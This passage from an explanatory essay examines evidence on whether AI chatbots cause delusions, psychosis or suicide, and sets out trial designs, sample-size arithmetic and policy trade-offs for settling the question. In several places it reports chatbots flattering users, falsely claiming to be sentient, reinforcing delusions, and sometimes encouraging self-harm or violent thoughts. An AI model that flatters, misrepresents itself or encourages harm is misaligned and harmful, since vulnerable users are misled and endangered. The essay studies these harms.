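### Signs that a chatbot was the cause

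Researchers can still look for patterns that coincidence would not produce, such as a cluster of cases soon after a company changes its chatbot. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts of harm that people had sent to a support group, the Human Line Project. Raters judged that 102 described delusions. In most of the 86 accounts with a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. That April, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations and acknowledged that an update had made its GPT-4o model excessively sycophantic.

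The timing is suggestive, but the group started collecting accounts in August 2025, so recent cases were probably the most likely to reach it. Morrin and colleagues present their findings as an early warning, not as evidence of cause. Bergson and colleagues also point out that 24 of their 28 cases came after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, but that period covered more than half the time they studied, and chatbot use was growing throughout. A sudden rise in hospital admissions after an update, followed by a fall when the company withdrew it, would be much more convincing.

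If chatbots cause delusions, heavy use should also come before the first symptoms. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) argues that some users drift towards delusions over days or weeks. However, someone who is becoming manic sleeps little and talks a great deal, so the illness could cause the all-night chatbot conversations. To tell which came first, researchers would need a record of chatbot use from before the person became ill.

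Chat logs can provide that record and also show who introduced an idea. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Anthis and colleagues obtained the logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm, often through the same support group, and used a language model to label the 391,562 messages. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Romantic declarations and claims of sentience were more common in longer conversations.

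Moore and colleagues chose logs that contained delusions and had no logs from people who stayed well for comparison. If chatbots are equally sycophantic about everyday topics such as recipes, sycophancy alone can't explain why these 19 people came to harm. The evidence that chatbots contribute to delusions would be stronger if logs showed them repeatedly introducing a delusional idea before the user had expressed anything like it.

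Recovery after someone stops using a chatbot is another useful sign that it contributed to their delusions. In Michigan Medicine's *AI chatbots spark mental health concerns, including psychosis risk*, a psychiatrist named Taylor says that some people's delusions faded once they were away from the chatbot, or even after they asked a different one. That would be surprising if these people were developing schizophrenia. But people who stop using a chatbot may also start sleeping properly and taking medication, which could explain their recovery.

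Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues describe such a case in *"You're Not Crazy"* (2025). A 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. She had been using it intensively, sleeping little and taking prescription stimulants. She recovered in hospital on antipsychotics, but relapsed after she stopped taking them and resumed using both the stimulants and the chatbot. The chatbot had encouraged her beliefs, but so many things changed at once that we can't tell from her recovery and relapse how much it contributed.

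Cases without any earlier psychosis, like hers, could still be coincidental, because the 270,000 coincidental cases would all be new ones too, and many would surprise the person's family. An unusual kind of patient would be more informative. Schizophrenia usually follows early symptoms in the late teens to mid-twenties, whereas the median age in the support group's accounts was 35. If hospitals recorded a surge of middle-aged patients with elaborate delusions, no hallucinations and no family history of psychosis, coincidence would be a poor explanation. Accounts sent to a support group can't establish a surge, because people in their thirties may be more likely to find the group or to have a partner who does.

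### How a chatbot might strengthen a delusion

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) proposes that chatbots and their users reinforce each other. The title refers to a rare condition in which two people share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his colleagues may be plotting against him. The chatbot agrees, because developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like agreement. He becomes more certain and writes something more extreme. Because each reply depends on the conversation so far, the chatbot's replies become more extreme too. Meanwhile, he spends less time with friends who might have disagreed.

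A simple model can illustrate how this could harm a few people and spare the rest. Suppose a reply raises a user's conviction by 1 point, and each rise leads to another that is g times as large. If g is less than 1, the total rise levels off at 1/(1 − g) points (2 points when g is 0.5, 10 points when g is 0.9). If g is 1 or more, conviction keeps growing until something interrupts the conversation. Isolation, lack of sleep or a tendency to psychosis might raise g, but nobody has measured g in real users.

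Dohnány and colleagues tested the idea by simulating conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. One played a user with a certain level of paranoia, and the other played a chatbot with one of six conversational styles, from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. In more than 300 conversations of ten turns, paranoia on either side increased paranoia on the other. Because no people took part, the simulation shows that this model adapts to paranoid text, which is one half of the loop, but not whether a person would respond as the simulated user did.

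The earlier experiments on sycophancy offer some support for the human half of the loop, since flattering advice made people less willing to make peace after a quarrel, but stubbornness in a quarrel is very different from psychosis. Delusions about television show that people can become convinced of strange things without anyone agreeing with them. Alexander suggests a different loop, in which a grand belief causes excitement that prevents sleep, and the lack of sleep makes the person more delusional. A chatbot might start that process, but taking the chatbot away would not necessarily stop it.

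If mutual reinforcement is common, doctors should see many co-author cases. The Vanderbilt team found none, but this is weaker evidence against the mechanism than it seems, because the team worked from medical notes. A doctor who hasn't read the conversations can hardly tell whether the chatbot helped build a belief or only agreed with it.

### Suicide and the evidence of a single conversation

Claims that chatbots cause suicides need the same checks. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. This figure counts people who confided in ChatGPT, many of whom were probably suicidal already. If 10 in every 100,000 users died by suicide each year for reasons unrelated to chatbots, there would be 100,000 such deaths a year among a billion users. If 1 in 20 of those people had told a chatbot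 about their suicidal thoughts, 5,000 families a year could find a distressing conversation after a death the chatbot did not cause.

Chatbots might also prevent some suicides. Dohnány and colleagues mention users who said a chatbot had reduced their suicidal thoughts. Prevented deaths don't lead to news stories or lawsuits, so a collection of tragic cases can't show whether chatbots raise or lower the total number of deaths.

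Which harm appears most common also depends on who collects the cases. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a review of news coverage, found that suicidal thoughts and behaviour were the most frequently reported outcome. In the Danish records, the most frequent outcome was worsened delusions. Of the 185 accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed, 11 mentioned suicidal thoughts and 4 described a death by suicide. Journalists have good reasons to report deaths, but this makes news coverage a poor guide to which harm is most common.

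The deaths of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who used Character.AI, and Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who used ChatGPT, received especially wide coverage. Moore and colleagues report that two legal organisations filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025, alleging harms that included dependency, delusions and suicide. The complaint that opens a lawsuit gives one side's account and may quote only the most damaging messages. Its claims remain allegations until the company has answered them and a court has examined the evidence.

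In a single case, a complete, dated log can show what the person wrote, how the chatbot replied, whether it directed them to help and whether its replies became more dangerous as the conversation went on. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, the chatbot often acknowledged the feelings of users who expressed suicidal thoughts, but in a small number of cases it encouraged self-harm. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged those thoughts a third of the time. One of the 19 users died by suicide. A company should fix a product that encourages a suicidal person to self-harm, even if nobody can prove that the replies changed what that person did.

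It is hard to prove from a chat log alone that a chatbot contributed to a suicide, because the log leaves out most of the person's life. A court can still reach a reasonable judgement about one death by combining the log with medical records and testimony from people who knew the person. But neither a verdict nor the number of lawsuits can establish how often chatbots contribute to suicide. The number of lawsuits depends on how many families discover the conversations and find a lawyer.

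To estimate chatbots' effect on deaths, researchers would need to know how chatbots replied to everyone who disclosed suicidal thoughts, including those who survived, and what happened to all those people afterwards. OpenAI has published some data on the replies. Its clinicians judged that a new version of GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, but the company gave no figures on what later happened to users.

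## Study designs that would settle the AI disputes

Many arguments about AI go wrong because people use evidence about the average user to answer questions about rare illnesses, or the reverse. The table matches four disputes to suitable study designs and lists results that should change people's minds.

| Dispute | Design | Should move people who doubt the harm | Should move people who suspect it |
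|---|---|---|---|
| Does a feature such as warmth, memory or agreement do harm? | Factorial trial with several doses | Harm rises with the dose | Even the highest dose does less than the smallest effect of interest |
| Do chatbots harm whole groups, including people who abstain? | Trials that randomise schools or year groups; releases staggered by region | Abstainers get lonelier where most others have access | Abstainers do equally well either way |
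| Does starting to use a companion do harm? | Delayed-access trial among people who have never used one | People who wait are better off a year later | The groups differ by less than the smallest effect of interest |
| Do chatbots cause rare cases of psychosis or suicide? | Case-control and case-crossover studies with chat logs | Heavy use was more common before the first symptoms than in similar people, or in the same people earlier | It was no more common, in a study large enough to detect a doubling of risk |

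### How many people a trial needs

In a simple trial with two equal groups, this is the number of people each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations (SD):

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Detecting a difference of 0.1 SD takes about 1,570 people per group, and detecting one of 0.05 SD takes four times as many.

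*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a significance threshold of 0.5% for new causal claims. This raises the sample needed to detect an effect of 0.1 SD from 1,570 to about 2,660 people per group. Researchers who adopt the stricter threshold but keep 1,570 per group will raise fewer false alarms and miss more real harms, because their chance of detecting an effect of that size will fall from 80% to about 50%.

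### Testing one feature at a time

If a company learns that its chatbot makes people slightly lonelier, it still doesn't know which feature to change. A factorial trial can help, because it randomises several features independently in the same group of people. Three levels of warmth, three levels of agreement, and memory on or off make 18 versions of the chatbot. To test warmth, researchers compare everyone who got the warmest setting with everyone who got the coldest, since the other features are balanced on average between the two groups.

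The trial needs 4,710 people, 1,570 for each level of warmth, and the same people also serve to test agreement and memory. Three separate trials would need 12,560. But finding out whether warmth does more harm when the chatbot also agrees with everything takes about four times as many people as finding an effect of the same size for warmth alone, so researchers should choose in advance which combination matters most.

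A trial with several doses is better than one with two. Kirk and colleagues found that attachment peaked at half the maximum friendliness, which a trial of only the coldest and warmest chatbots would have missed.

Researchers also have to avoid changing two things at once. In *“Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots” Questions for the Record*, a set of written answers to US senators, American Psychological Association psychologist Prinstein (2025) suggests comparing how adolescents handle a disagreement with a person and with an agreeable chatbot. The study would measure their problem-solving and emotional control. But the chatbot differs from the person in two ways, because it is a machine and it is agreeable. Adding a chatbot that argues back would show which of these matters.

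### Schools and regions

To learn what happens when a teenager's friends use chatbots too, researchers have to randomise groups. This takes more people, because pupils in the same year group resemble one another and each additional pupil adds less information. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that lies between groups. If it is 0.02 and each year group has 133 pupils, the required sample grows by a factor called the design effect:

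1 + (133 − 1) × 0.02 ≈ 3.6

Detecting 0.1 SD then takes about 5,700 pupils per arm, or 43 year groups. Recruiting more pupils from the same year groups would hardly help. At this correlation, 133 pupils from one year group provide about as much information as 37 independently sampled pupils, and a year group of any size would provide no more than 50 such pupils would.

These numbers resemble those of the Bradford social media trial. According to its trial registry entry, ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial* (2026), researchers will randomise 30 to 36 year groups within 10 to 12 schools. With 4,000 pupils and an intraclass correlation of 0.02, a simple comparison could reliably detect differences as small as about 0.17 SD. Adjusting for pupils' anxiety at the start would make smaller differences detectable, but the trial could still easily miss an effect as small as the benefit of leaving Facebook.

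Researchers could adapt the Bradford social media trial to study AI companions. In that trial, one group gets an app that limits social media to an hour a day and blocks it at night, while the other gets the same app with only tracking switched on. A version that blocked companion apps would also record how many pupils in the comparison group used them. Randomising year groups within a school keeps the schools comparable, but pupils have friends and siblings in other years, so some of the effect would reach the comparison group.

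For claims about learning, *AI-Integrated Learning Management System for Middle School* (2026) proposes randomising classrooms or schools, because students given AI help may share it with classmates. If schools won't accept going without the software, the fallback is a stepped-wedge trial, in which all schools eventually get it, in successive waves. But no comparison group remains after the last wave, so this design is poor at detecting harms that take years to appear.

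Companies can stagger releases too. Change.org, a petition website, introduced an AI writing tool region by region. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used the release dates for a difference-in-differences analysis of 279,131 petitions. The tool changed how people wrote, but their petitions did no better. A company could make such a study much stronger by choosing the order of regions at random.

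Most companies release a new model to everyone at once. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026) points out that this leaves no unexposed group, and that a marketing campaign in the same week can distort a before-and-after comparison. Keeping some users on the old version would solve the problem, but many companies won't tolerate the inconvenience. The paper instead proposes comparing users of the same version who rely on different capabilities, since an update may improve some capabilities more than others. This could work for engagement but is less promising for loneliness, which probably changes differently over time in people who use a chatbot for company than in people who use it for programming, even without an update.

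### People who have not started

A delayed-access trial tests the effect of starting to use an AI companion. Researchers recruit people who have never used one but want to, and pay a random half of them to wait a year. Like the joining trial Felton describes for social media, this design encourages people not to start, but only for a fixed period.

Some people paid to wait will use a companion anyway, and some in the other group will never start. If 20% of the first group and 80% of the second use one during the year, the rates of use differ by only 60 percentage points. An effect of 0.1 SD on the people whose behaviour the payment changes then becomes a difference of 0.06 SD between the groups. Detecting that difference takes about 4,360 people per group.

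People who have never used AI are also getting harder to find, and some users refuse to go without it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked experienced programmers to do a random half of their tasks without AI. More programmers declined to take part than in its earlier study, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. METR concluded that its estimate of how much AI helps was probably too low, because it was missing the people and tasks that AI helps most. In a trial of AI companions, the people most eager to use one would be the most likely to refuse to take part, and they may also be the people companions help or harm most.

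### What is different about studying a chatbot

Researchers should compare people according to the chatbot version they were randomly given, even though two people with the same version can have completely different conversations, unlike patients in a drug trial group, who all get the same pill. Comparing users who received warm replies with users who received cold ones would lose the benefit of randomisation, because a lonely person may prompt warmer replies from any version. Researchers can use chat logs to check that the versions differed as intended.

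Models also change during a study. The *Principles and Guidelines* recommend fixing the version, but the company may have replaced it by the time the results appear. METR's first study found that AI made programmers' tasks take 19% longer in early 2025. In the later study, ten of the same programmers took 18% less time with AI, although the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. One remedy is to study measurable features instead of brands. Kirk's team rated 100 models for friendliness on the same scale as its own versions, so its results can help predict the effects of a new model with a similar rating, if friendliness is what matters.

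People in the comparison group may use AI anyway. If half of them do, and everyone in the treatment group does, the measured effect is halved and the trial needs four times as many people to detect it.

AI companies have a complete record of how each person uses their products, and they can change a product for a random tenth of users. Television researchers never had a complete record of what each child watched, and they could not change a programme for a random tenth of households.

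### Rare harms

Detecting a doubling of a 1-in-10,000 risk would require 235,000 people per group, with only about 24 cases expected in one group and 47 in the other. No university can run a trial that large, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could, by giving a new safeguard, such as a limit on very long conversations, to a random group of users first. The company would also need to know who became ill, which chat logs alone can't establish.

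A case-control study needs far fewer people because it starts with patients. Researchers recruit people who have just had a first episode of psychosis and similar people who have not, then compare the two groups' chatbot use before the illness began. If 10% of the comparison group used a chatbot for more than an hour a day, and such use doubles the risk, about 18% of the patients will have used one that much. About 280 people in each group would then give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the rate assumed earlier, 27 new cases per 100,000 people a year, a region of just over a million people would have enough new patients in one year.

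Hospitals would have to recruit every new patient, whatever the suspected cause. The 185 accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed can't serve as the patients because everyone who sent one already linked the harm to a chatbot, so every patient would be a chatbot user even if chatbots were harmless. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* suggests that doctors consider asking patients which chatbots they use, what for and how often. Researchers must ask the comparison group the same questions, and preferably check logs, because families looking for an explanation may remember more chatbot use than other families.

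Even then, heavy users may be more isolated or more prone to illness than other people. A case-crossover study avoids this problem by comparing each patient with the same patient at another time. As *The case-crossover design via penalized regression* explains, a person's constant characteristics don't affect the result, even if nobody measured them.

Suppose researchers have the logs of 200 people who developed mania. They compare the week before the first symptoms with a week two months earlier.

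- 60 people used a chatbot after midnight only in the later week.
- 30 did so only in the earlier week.
- 110 behaved the same way in both weeks, so they contribute nothing to the estimate.

The odds ratio is 60/30, or 2. A study would need only about 70 people whose use differed between the weeks to have an 80% chance of detecting a ratio that large.

Part of that ratio could arise because everyone is using chatbots more. *Medication safety research by observational study design* describes a correction, the case-time-control study, which makes the same comparison in people who stayed well. If the ratio in the well group is 1.2, the patients' corrected ratio is 2/1.2, or about 1.7.

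The length of the window also matters, because one day would be too short if users drift into delusion as gradually as *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* suggests. A case-crossover study can't detect harm that builds up over years. *The Flares of Low back pain with Activity Research Study (FLAReS)*, a protocol for back pain research, places one inside a cohort study, which helps to separate short-term triggers from cumulative effects.

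A case-crossover design does not remove confounders that change from week to week. *An Association between Initiation of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors and Suicide* reports a case-crossover study that used Swedish national registers to examine suicide among people starting a common type of antidepressant. People often start antidepressants because they are getting worse, so starting the drugs could be associated with suicide even if the drugs are harmless. All-night chatbot conversations may likewise be an early symptom of illness. Researchers would therefore need to date the first sleepless nights and odd remarks from messages, relatives and medical notes, and count only chatbot use before then.

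### Ethics and access to data

Even assigning people a delay, a safeguard or help with cutting down carries risks. The registry entry for the Bradford trial lists missed social events and bullying as risks for pupils with restricted phones. Researchers would probably exclude people with a history of psychosis from a trial of AI companions. That would protect them, but the results would not apply to some of the people at greatest risk.

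Prinstein asks for three kinds of access to company data: anonymised conversations, the models and their training data, and a way to link chatbot use to surveys or health records with the user's full consent. The link to health records would help most in studying rare harms. Moore and colleagues obtained usable logs from 19 people, so some users will share even painful conversations. But volunteers may differ from those who refuse, and people who have died can't consent.

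Swedish ethics boards can waive consent for research on existing registers. A waiver is harder to justify for chat logs, which may contain a person's affairs, fears and friends' names, and removing the user's name does little to hide who they are. A secure research centre could reduce the intrusion by extracting only a few weekly figures, such as hours of use after midnight, without releasing the text.

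Companies could run many of these studies themselves, but they could also publish only the results they like. Outsiders would have more reason to trust the results if the company publicly registered each study plan and gave independent scientists the final say over the analysis and text. Prinstein goes further and wants scientists without conflicts of interest to have a legal right to the data. He supports the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a US bill on access to social media data. Senator Chris Coons, who co-leads the bill, said in 2025 that he was developing a similar one for AI companies.

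Critics of the companies have interests as well. Fairplay (2026), a group that campaigns for laws on chatbots, announced that it was joining a research coalition on AI's psychological harms. The coalition, which Prinstein also supports, invites adults to submit anonymous stories of significant changes after prolonged use of AI. These stories may reveal new kinds of harm, but they come from people who already suspect AI, and researchers cannot check anonymous accounts against medical records.

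### Getting opponents to run one study together

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together and agree beforehand how they will interpret the results. Registered reports also commit researchers to a plan in advance, but one side can write the whole plan.

*Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) is a good example of researchers who disagree designing experiments together. When people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate, they often estimate that more women like her are "bank tellers and active feminists" than are bank tellers, which is impossible. Hertwig thought some people took "and" to mean both groups combined, while Kahneman thought people were judging by resemblance to a stereotype. They designed three experiments, and Mellers acted as arbiter and collected the data.

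Kahneman correctly predicted that Hertwig's clearer wording would not remove the error when people also had to estimate another group, such as schoolteachers. But the wording did remove it when people judged one group alone, which Kahneman called "a complete surprise". The two still disagreed at the end, but each conceded something.

Their protocol asks each side to name results that would change its mind at least somewhat, and to record in advance how it would explain results it doesn't expect. Each side may propose one further experiment. The arbiter controls the data and can publish with one side if the other refuses to cooperate. An *Erratum* (2001) acknowledges that Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke had already done something similar. *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (2026) reports that such projects have since become common in psychology. The Adversarial Collaboration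 Project at the University of Pennsylvania, which supports them, also expects each side to describe the other's position in terms the other accepts as fair.

### A draft agreement on companion chatbots

The parties to this invented agreement are critics, who believe that companion apps make teenagers lonelier, and sceptics, who doubt it.

1. **Question.** After a year, are 14-year-olds who start using a companion app lonelier than they would have been without it?
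2. **Design.** The arbiter recruits 8,720 who have never used a companion but want to try one, and pays a random half to wait a year. The rest receive the same sum for answering questionnaires and are free to start.
3. **Outcome.** The main result is the score on one established loneliness questionnaire after 12 months. Neither side may replace it later.
4. **Exposure.** With consent from the teenagers and their parents, the arbiter measures use from phone and app logs.
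5. **Smallest effect of interest.** This is 0.10 SD among teenagers who would use a companion unless paid to wait.
6. **Grounds for rejecting the result.** Both sides will call the trial a failure if companion use differs by less than 40 percentage points between the groups, or if typical users chat for less than 10 minutes a day. Neither may add further grounds after seeing the data.
7. **Limits.** Neither side will cite the result as evidence about psychosis, suicide or effects on schoolmates.
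8. **Further studies.** The critics may follow up with a trial that randomises year groups, and the sceptics with a trial among isolated teenagers.
9. **Publication.** The arbiter holds the data and publishes within six months of the last questionnaire, with or without both sides.

They also agree how to read the 95% confidence interval for the increase in loneliness:

| Interval | Agreed reading |
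|---|---|
| Entirely above 0.10 SD | The harm is large enough to matter, and the sceptics say so |
| Above zero but including 0.10 | Companions do some harm, and its importance remains open |
| Includes both zero and 0.10 | The trial has not settled the question |
| Includes zero and lies below 0.10, or lies between them | Any average harm is too small to matter, and the critics say so |
| Entirely below zero | Companions reduce loneliness in this group |

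If companion use differs between the groups by the expected 60 percentage points, the interval will extend about 0.07 SD on either side of the estimate. The trial would then have an 80% chance of detecting harm of 0.10 SD, and the same chance of ruling out harm that large if companions have no effect. Dropouts would lower both chances, so the arbiter should recruit extra teenagers.

The smallest effect of interest would probably be the hardest item to negotiate. Critics could reasonably argue that even 0.05 SD matters when millions of teenagers use these apps. That threshold would require recruiting about 35,000 teenagers instead of 8,720.

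## Acting before the evidence is complete

The trial that critics and sceptics of companion apps might agree on would take more than a year, and teenagers will go on using chatbots in the meantime. Whether to act is therefore a separate question from whether anyone has proved that chatbots harm them. A government that waits for more conclusive evidence, as a scientist can, has decided to leave chatbots as they are for now. That decision may be right, but the government needs a reason for it.

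### A reminder and a ban

A simple rule is to act when

p × H > C

Here p is the probability that the harm is real, H is the harm the measure would avert if the harm is real, and C is the cost of the measure. Acting is worthwhile when p is greater than C/H. A cheap measure can pass this test even if the harm is unlikely, and an expensive one can fail it even if the harm is more likely than not.

In a hypothetical country with a million teenagers, some researchers suspect that chatbots cause 10,000 cases of teenage depression each year. A fair reading of the evidence gives this a 20% chance of being true.

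Chatbots could remind users to take a break during long conversations. The American Psychological Association has recommended something similar: periodic notifications that tell young people they are talking to a bot or suggest that they seek out human company (Chatterjee, 2025). Suppose a reminder would prevent 5% of the cases, and the annoyance to users and the programming work would together be as bad as 10 cases of depression.

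The other measure is a ban for minors that keeps half of them off chatbots and so prevents half of the cases. The harm it would do is harder to estimate. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of more than 24,000 students in England, 2.7% of whom used chatbots for this purpose. At that rate, the ban would take this support away from about 13,500 teenagers. If a tenth of them became depressed as a result, that would be 1,350 cases. This is probably an overestimate, because nearly all the English students who used chatbots this way were also getting help elsewhere. Losing homework help and entertainment, and having to prove one's age, might together be as bad as another 650 cases, though that figure is a value judgement, stated here so that other people can dispute it.

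| | Break reminder | Ban for minors |
|---|---|---|
| Cases averted each year if the harm is real | 500 | 5,000 |
| Expected cases averted, at a 20% probability | 100 | 1,000 |
| Cost, in equivalent cases | 10 | 2,000 |
| Worth doing if the probability is above | 2% | 40% |

The same evidence justifies the reminder but not the ban. People can support the reminder and oppose the ban without claiming either that chatbots are dangerous or that they are safe.

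If better evidence raised the probability of harm to 50%, the ban would be better than doing nothing, but it could still be worse than another option. Suppose a law against flattering and guilt-tripping young users would avert 4,000 cases if the harm is real, with drawbacks equivalent to 200 cases. The ban would avert 1,000 more cases, but its drawbacks would be greater by the equivalent of 1,800 cases, so it would be the worse choice even if the harm were certain.

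The rule also helps to decide whether a study is worth its cost. If the probability of harm is 20%, the government should not impose the ban. But a trial that could settle the matter would have a 20% chance of revealing a real harm, in which case the ban would have a net benefit equivalent to preventing 3,000 cases a year. On average, the trial is therefore worth 600 cases a year, if no less burdensome measure is available.

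It also matters how easily a measure can be reversed. A company can switch off a reminder as soon as a trial shows it is useless, but legislators seldom repeal a ban that quickly, and by the time they do, companies will have built age checks and collected people's documents. Some harms are also hard to reverse, which is a reason to act on them sooner.

The rule's obvious weakness is that nobody measures p directly. A campaigner can also justify almost anything by multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous harm, such as the ruin of a generation. A partial safeguard is to consider equally remote dangers of the proposed measure, such as a suicidal teenager losing his only confidant.

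### Leaded petrol

The strongest argument for acting early comes from harms that people recognised decades too late. In 1921, engineers at General Motors found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped car engines from knocking, and leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous. In October 1924, five workers died and dozens fell ill, some with violent hallucinations, at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey that made the additive.

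The US Surgeon General held a conference on leaded petrol the following May. Alice Hamilton, an expert on industrial poisons, and the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson both warned against the fuel. Henderson predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. A government committee then examined 252 men in Ohio, many of whom worked with cars, and saw no good grounds for a ban. It warned that slower diseases might still appear with wider use and recommended that the government continue the research.

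The government left most of that work to the industry. Robert Kehoe was the leading authority on lead for about forty years, and his laboratory depended on money from the companies that made and sold the additive. Kehoe held that lead was naturally present in the body, that small amounts were harmless, and that critics should prove otherwise.

In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson pointed out that the lead levels Kehoe considered natural were only typical. Patterson estimated that ordinary Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as their distant ancestors. Comparisons between people with more and less exposure had missed the harm they all shared, and Haidt fears that surveys of social media do the same. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues found that children with a lot of lead in their milk teeth scored about 4 IQ points lower than those with little. The United States had started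 reducing the lead in petrol by then, but did not ban leaded petrol for road vehicles until 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

The rule would have favoured Henderson in 1925 even if the probability of harm had been modest. Exposure was going to be nearly universal, lead stays in the soil for decades, and refiners had other ways to prevent knocking, such as blending in alcohol, though these had drawbacks too. But the comparison with lead favours those who want to regulate chatbots, because people knew lead was poisonous before anyone put it in petrol, whereas nobody had comparable knowledge about conversations with a machine. Choosing lead as the precedent is also as selective as listing only the fears that proved unfounded.

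### What a false alarm costs

Restrictions adopted on weak evidence also do harm, though it is less visible than a poisoning. Nobody counted what readers lost to the Comics Code, for example. Restricting chatbots could deprive people of medical and emotional support. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) attributes people's use of chatbots for mental health partly to a shortage of therapists and gaps in insurance. The Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against harmful technology, accepts in *What Is AI Doing to Humans* that AI can reduce symptoms of depression and support learning.

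A false alarm also takes attention away from other problems. Among the English students who turned to chatbots for mental health support, about two-thirds wanted more support than they were getting, and a ban would not provide it. If a legislature spends its one debate on teenage mental health arguing about chatbots, it may never discuss how long a 15-year-old has to wait to see a counsellor.

### When the industry holds the evidence

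Kehoe's role in the history of lead is a reason to ask who pays for chatbot research and who controls the data. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how companies can bias a field without faking results. The simplest way is to keep inconvenient findings private, as asbestos companies and Exxon did. Technology companies have more to keep private than most because their products constantly collect data on users. Their scientists also usually need permission to publish.

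A company can also fund honest outside researchers whose methods happen to suit it. Suppose half of the researchers in a field prefer two-week trials, which would miss a slow harm, and half prefer studies lasting years. If a company pays only for the two-week trials, most new papers will report no harm. A company can also pay for research on other causes of a harm. Coca-Cola supported studies linking obesity to lack of exercise, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues think technology companies similarly favour research on users' behaviour over research on product design.

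Their most telling examples concern Meta. In one study of Facebook's benefits for well-being, the company's researchers counted results as significant at p < 0.1. The 2020 election project, which produced the large trial of leaving Facebook and Instagram, used a stricter standard. It found that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6% (p = 0.015), but the p-value rose to 0.076 after correction for multiple tests, so the researchers treated the result as non-significant. Correcting for multiple tests is good practice, so the problem is the looser standard for benefits. Meta also introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the project without telling the journals' reviewers, so the platforms may have been less harmful than usual at the time.

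Registered reports don't fully solve the problem when a company supplies the data. Its staff could analyse the data privately and propose a joint study only if they like the result. In an ongoing project with the Center for Open Science, Meta provides data on teenage users to four research teams but does not let them request the posts those teenagers saw. Yet Meta's own research found that content related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers.

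Some of Bak-Coleman and colleagues' other evidence is weaker. They suspect that many researchers fail to disclose funding, because Meta lists more than a thousand people it has supported, while a search found only 472 independent academic papers that acknowledge its money. But this compares people with papers, and a person with a fellowship may not have published anything yet. They also write that observational studies consistently find that social media causes harm, which is hard to reconcile with the conflicting cohort studies from Manchester and the United States.

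### Orben and Matias's proposal

In her 2020 account of technology panics, Amy Orben attributed much of the delay to scientists starting afresh with every new medium. *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (Orben and Matias, 2025) assigns more of the responsibility to companies. According to the University of Cambridge's summary, Orben and Matias describe a failing cycle in which companies release products to millions of people with little safety research, leaving that work to independent scientists who lack money and data. Good evidence of cause therefore arrives late, if at all. Without it, governments struggle to regulate, and unregulated companies have little reason to pay for safety research.

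Molly Russell, a 14-year-old British girl, died by suicide. Her father had her phone, but technology companies took years to give the coroner data about her final months, according to Consumer Reports' *Bad If True*. The coroner eventually named the negative effects of online content as one cause of her death, while researchers were still debating whether such effects exist.

One remedy Orben and Matias propose is a public registry where people can report harms, much as they already report polluted rivers. Officials could also add a note about AI to existing records of deaths or domestic violence. Consumer Reports, an American organisation that tests products, describes a related "Bad if true" list of suspected harms. A harm could be listed before anyone had confirmed it. It would move up, down or off the list as evidence arrived, and researchers could cite its entry when applying for funding.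 Consumer Reports has an interest in this proposal because it campaigns for consumers and would like its own members to supply some of the reports.

The other main proposal is to set a level of "minimum viable evidence", the amount of evidence of harm needed to start testing fixes. Orben says scientists often have to show that a technology causes harm before they can test a fix. She and Matias would have them investigate harms and test fixes at the same time, with the threshold set by panels, which might consist of affected communities, members of the public or experts making rapid assessments.

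A chatbot company could give a break reminder to a random half of its users now, without first proving that long conversations are harmful. If those users slept better and felt less lonely than the other half, the trial would show that the reminder helps and would also provide some evidence of the harm.

Orben and Matias would lower the threshold for acting against a company that obstructs independent research and hides its own safety tests. This gives companies an incentive to cooperate, and secrecy is sometimes evidence of harm. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a product is harmful, and that companies hide 90% of studies that find harm but only 30% of those that don't. Learning that a company has hidden its study then raises the probability of harm to 43%, which in the invented country would be just enough to justify the ban. But if companies hide nearly everything, to protect users'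 privacy or trade secrets, a hidden study is almost no evidence of harm.

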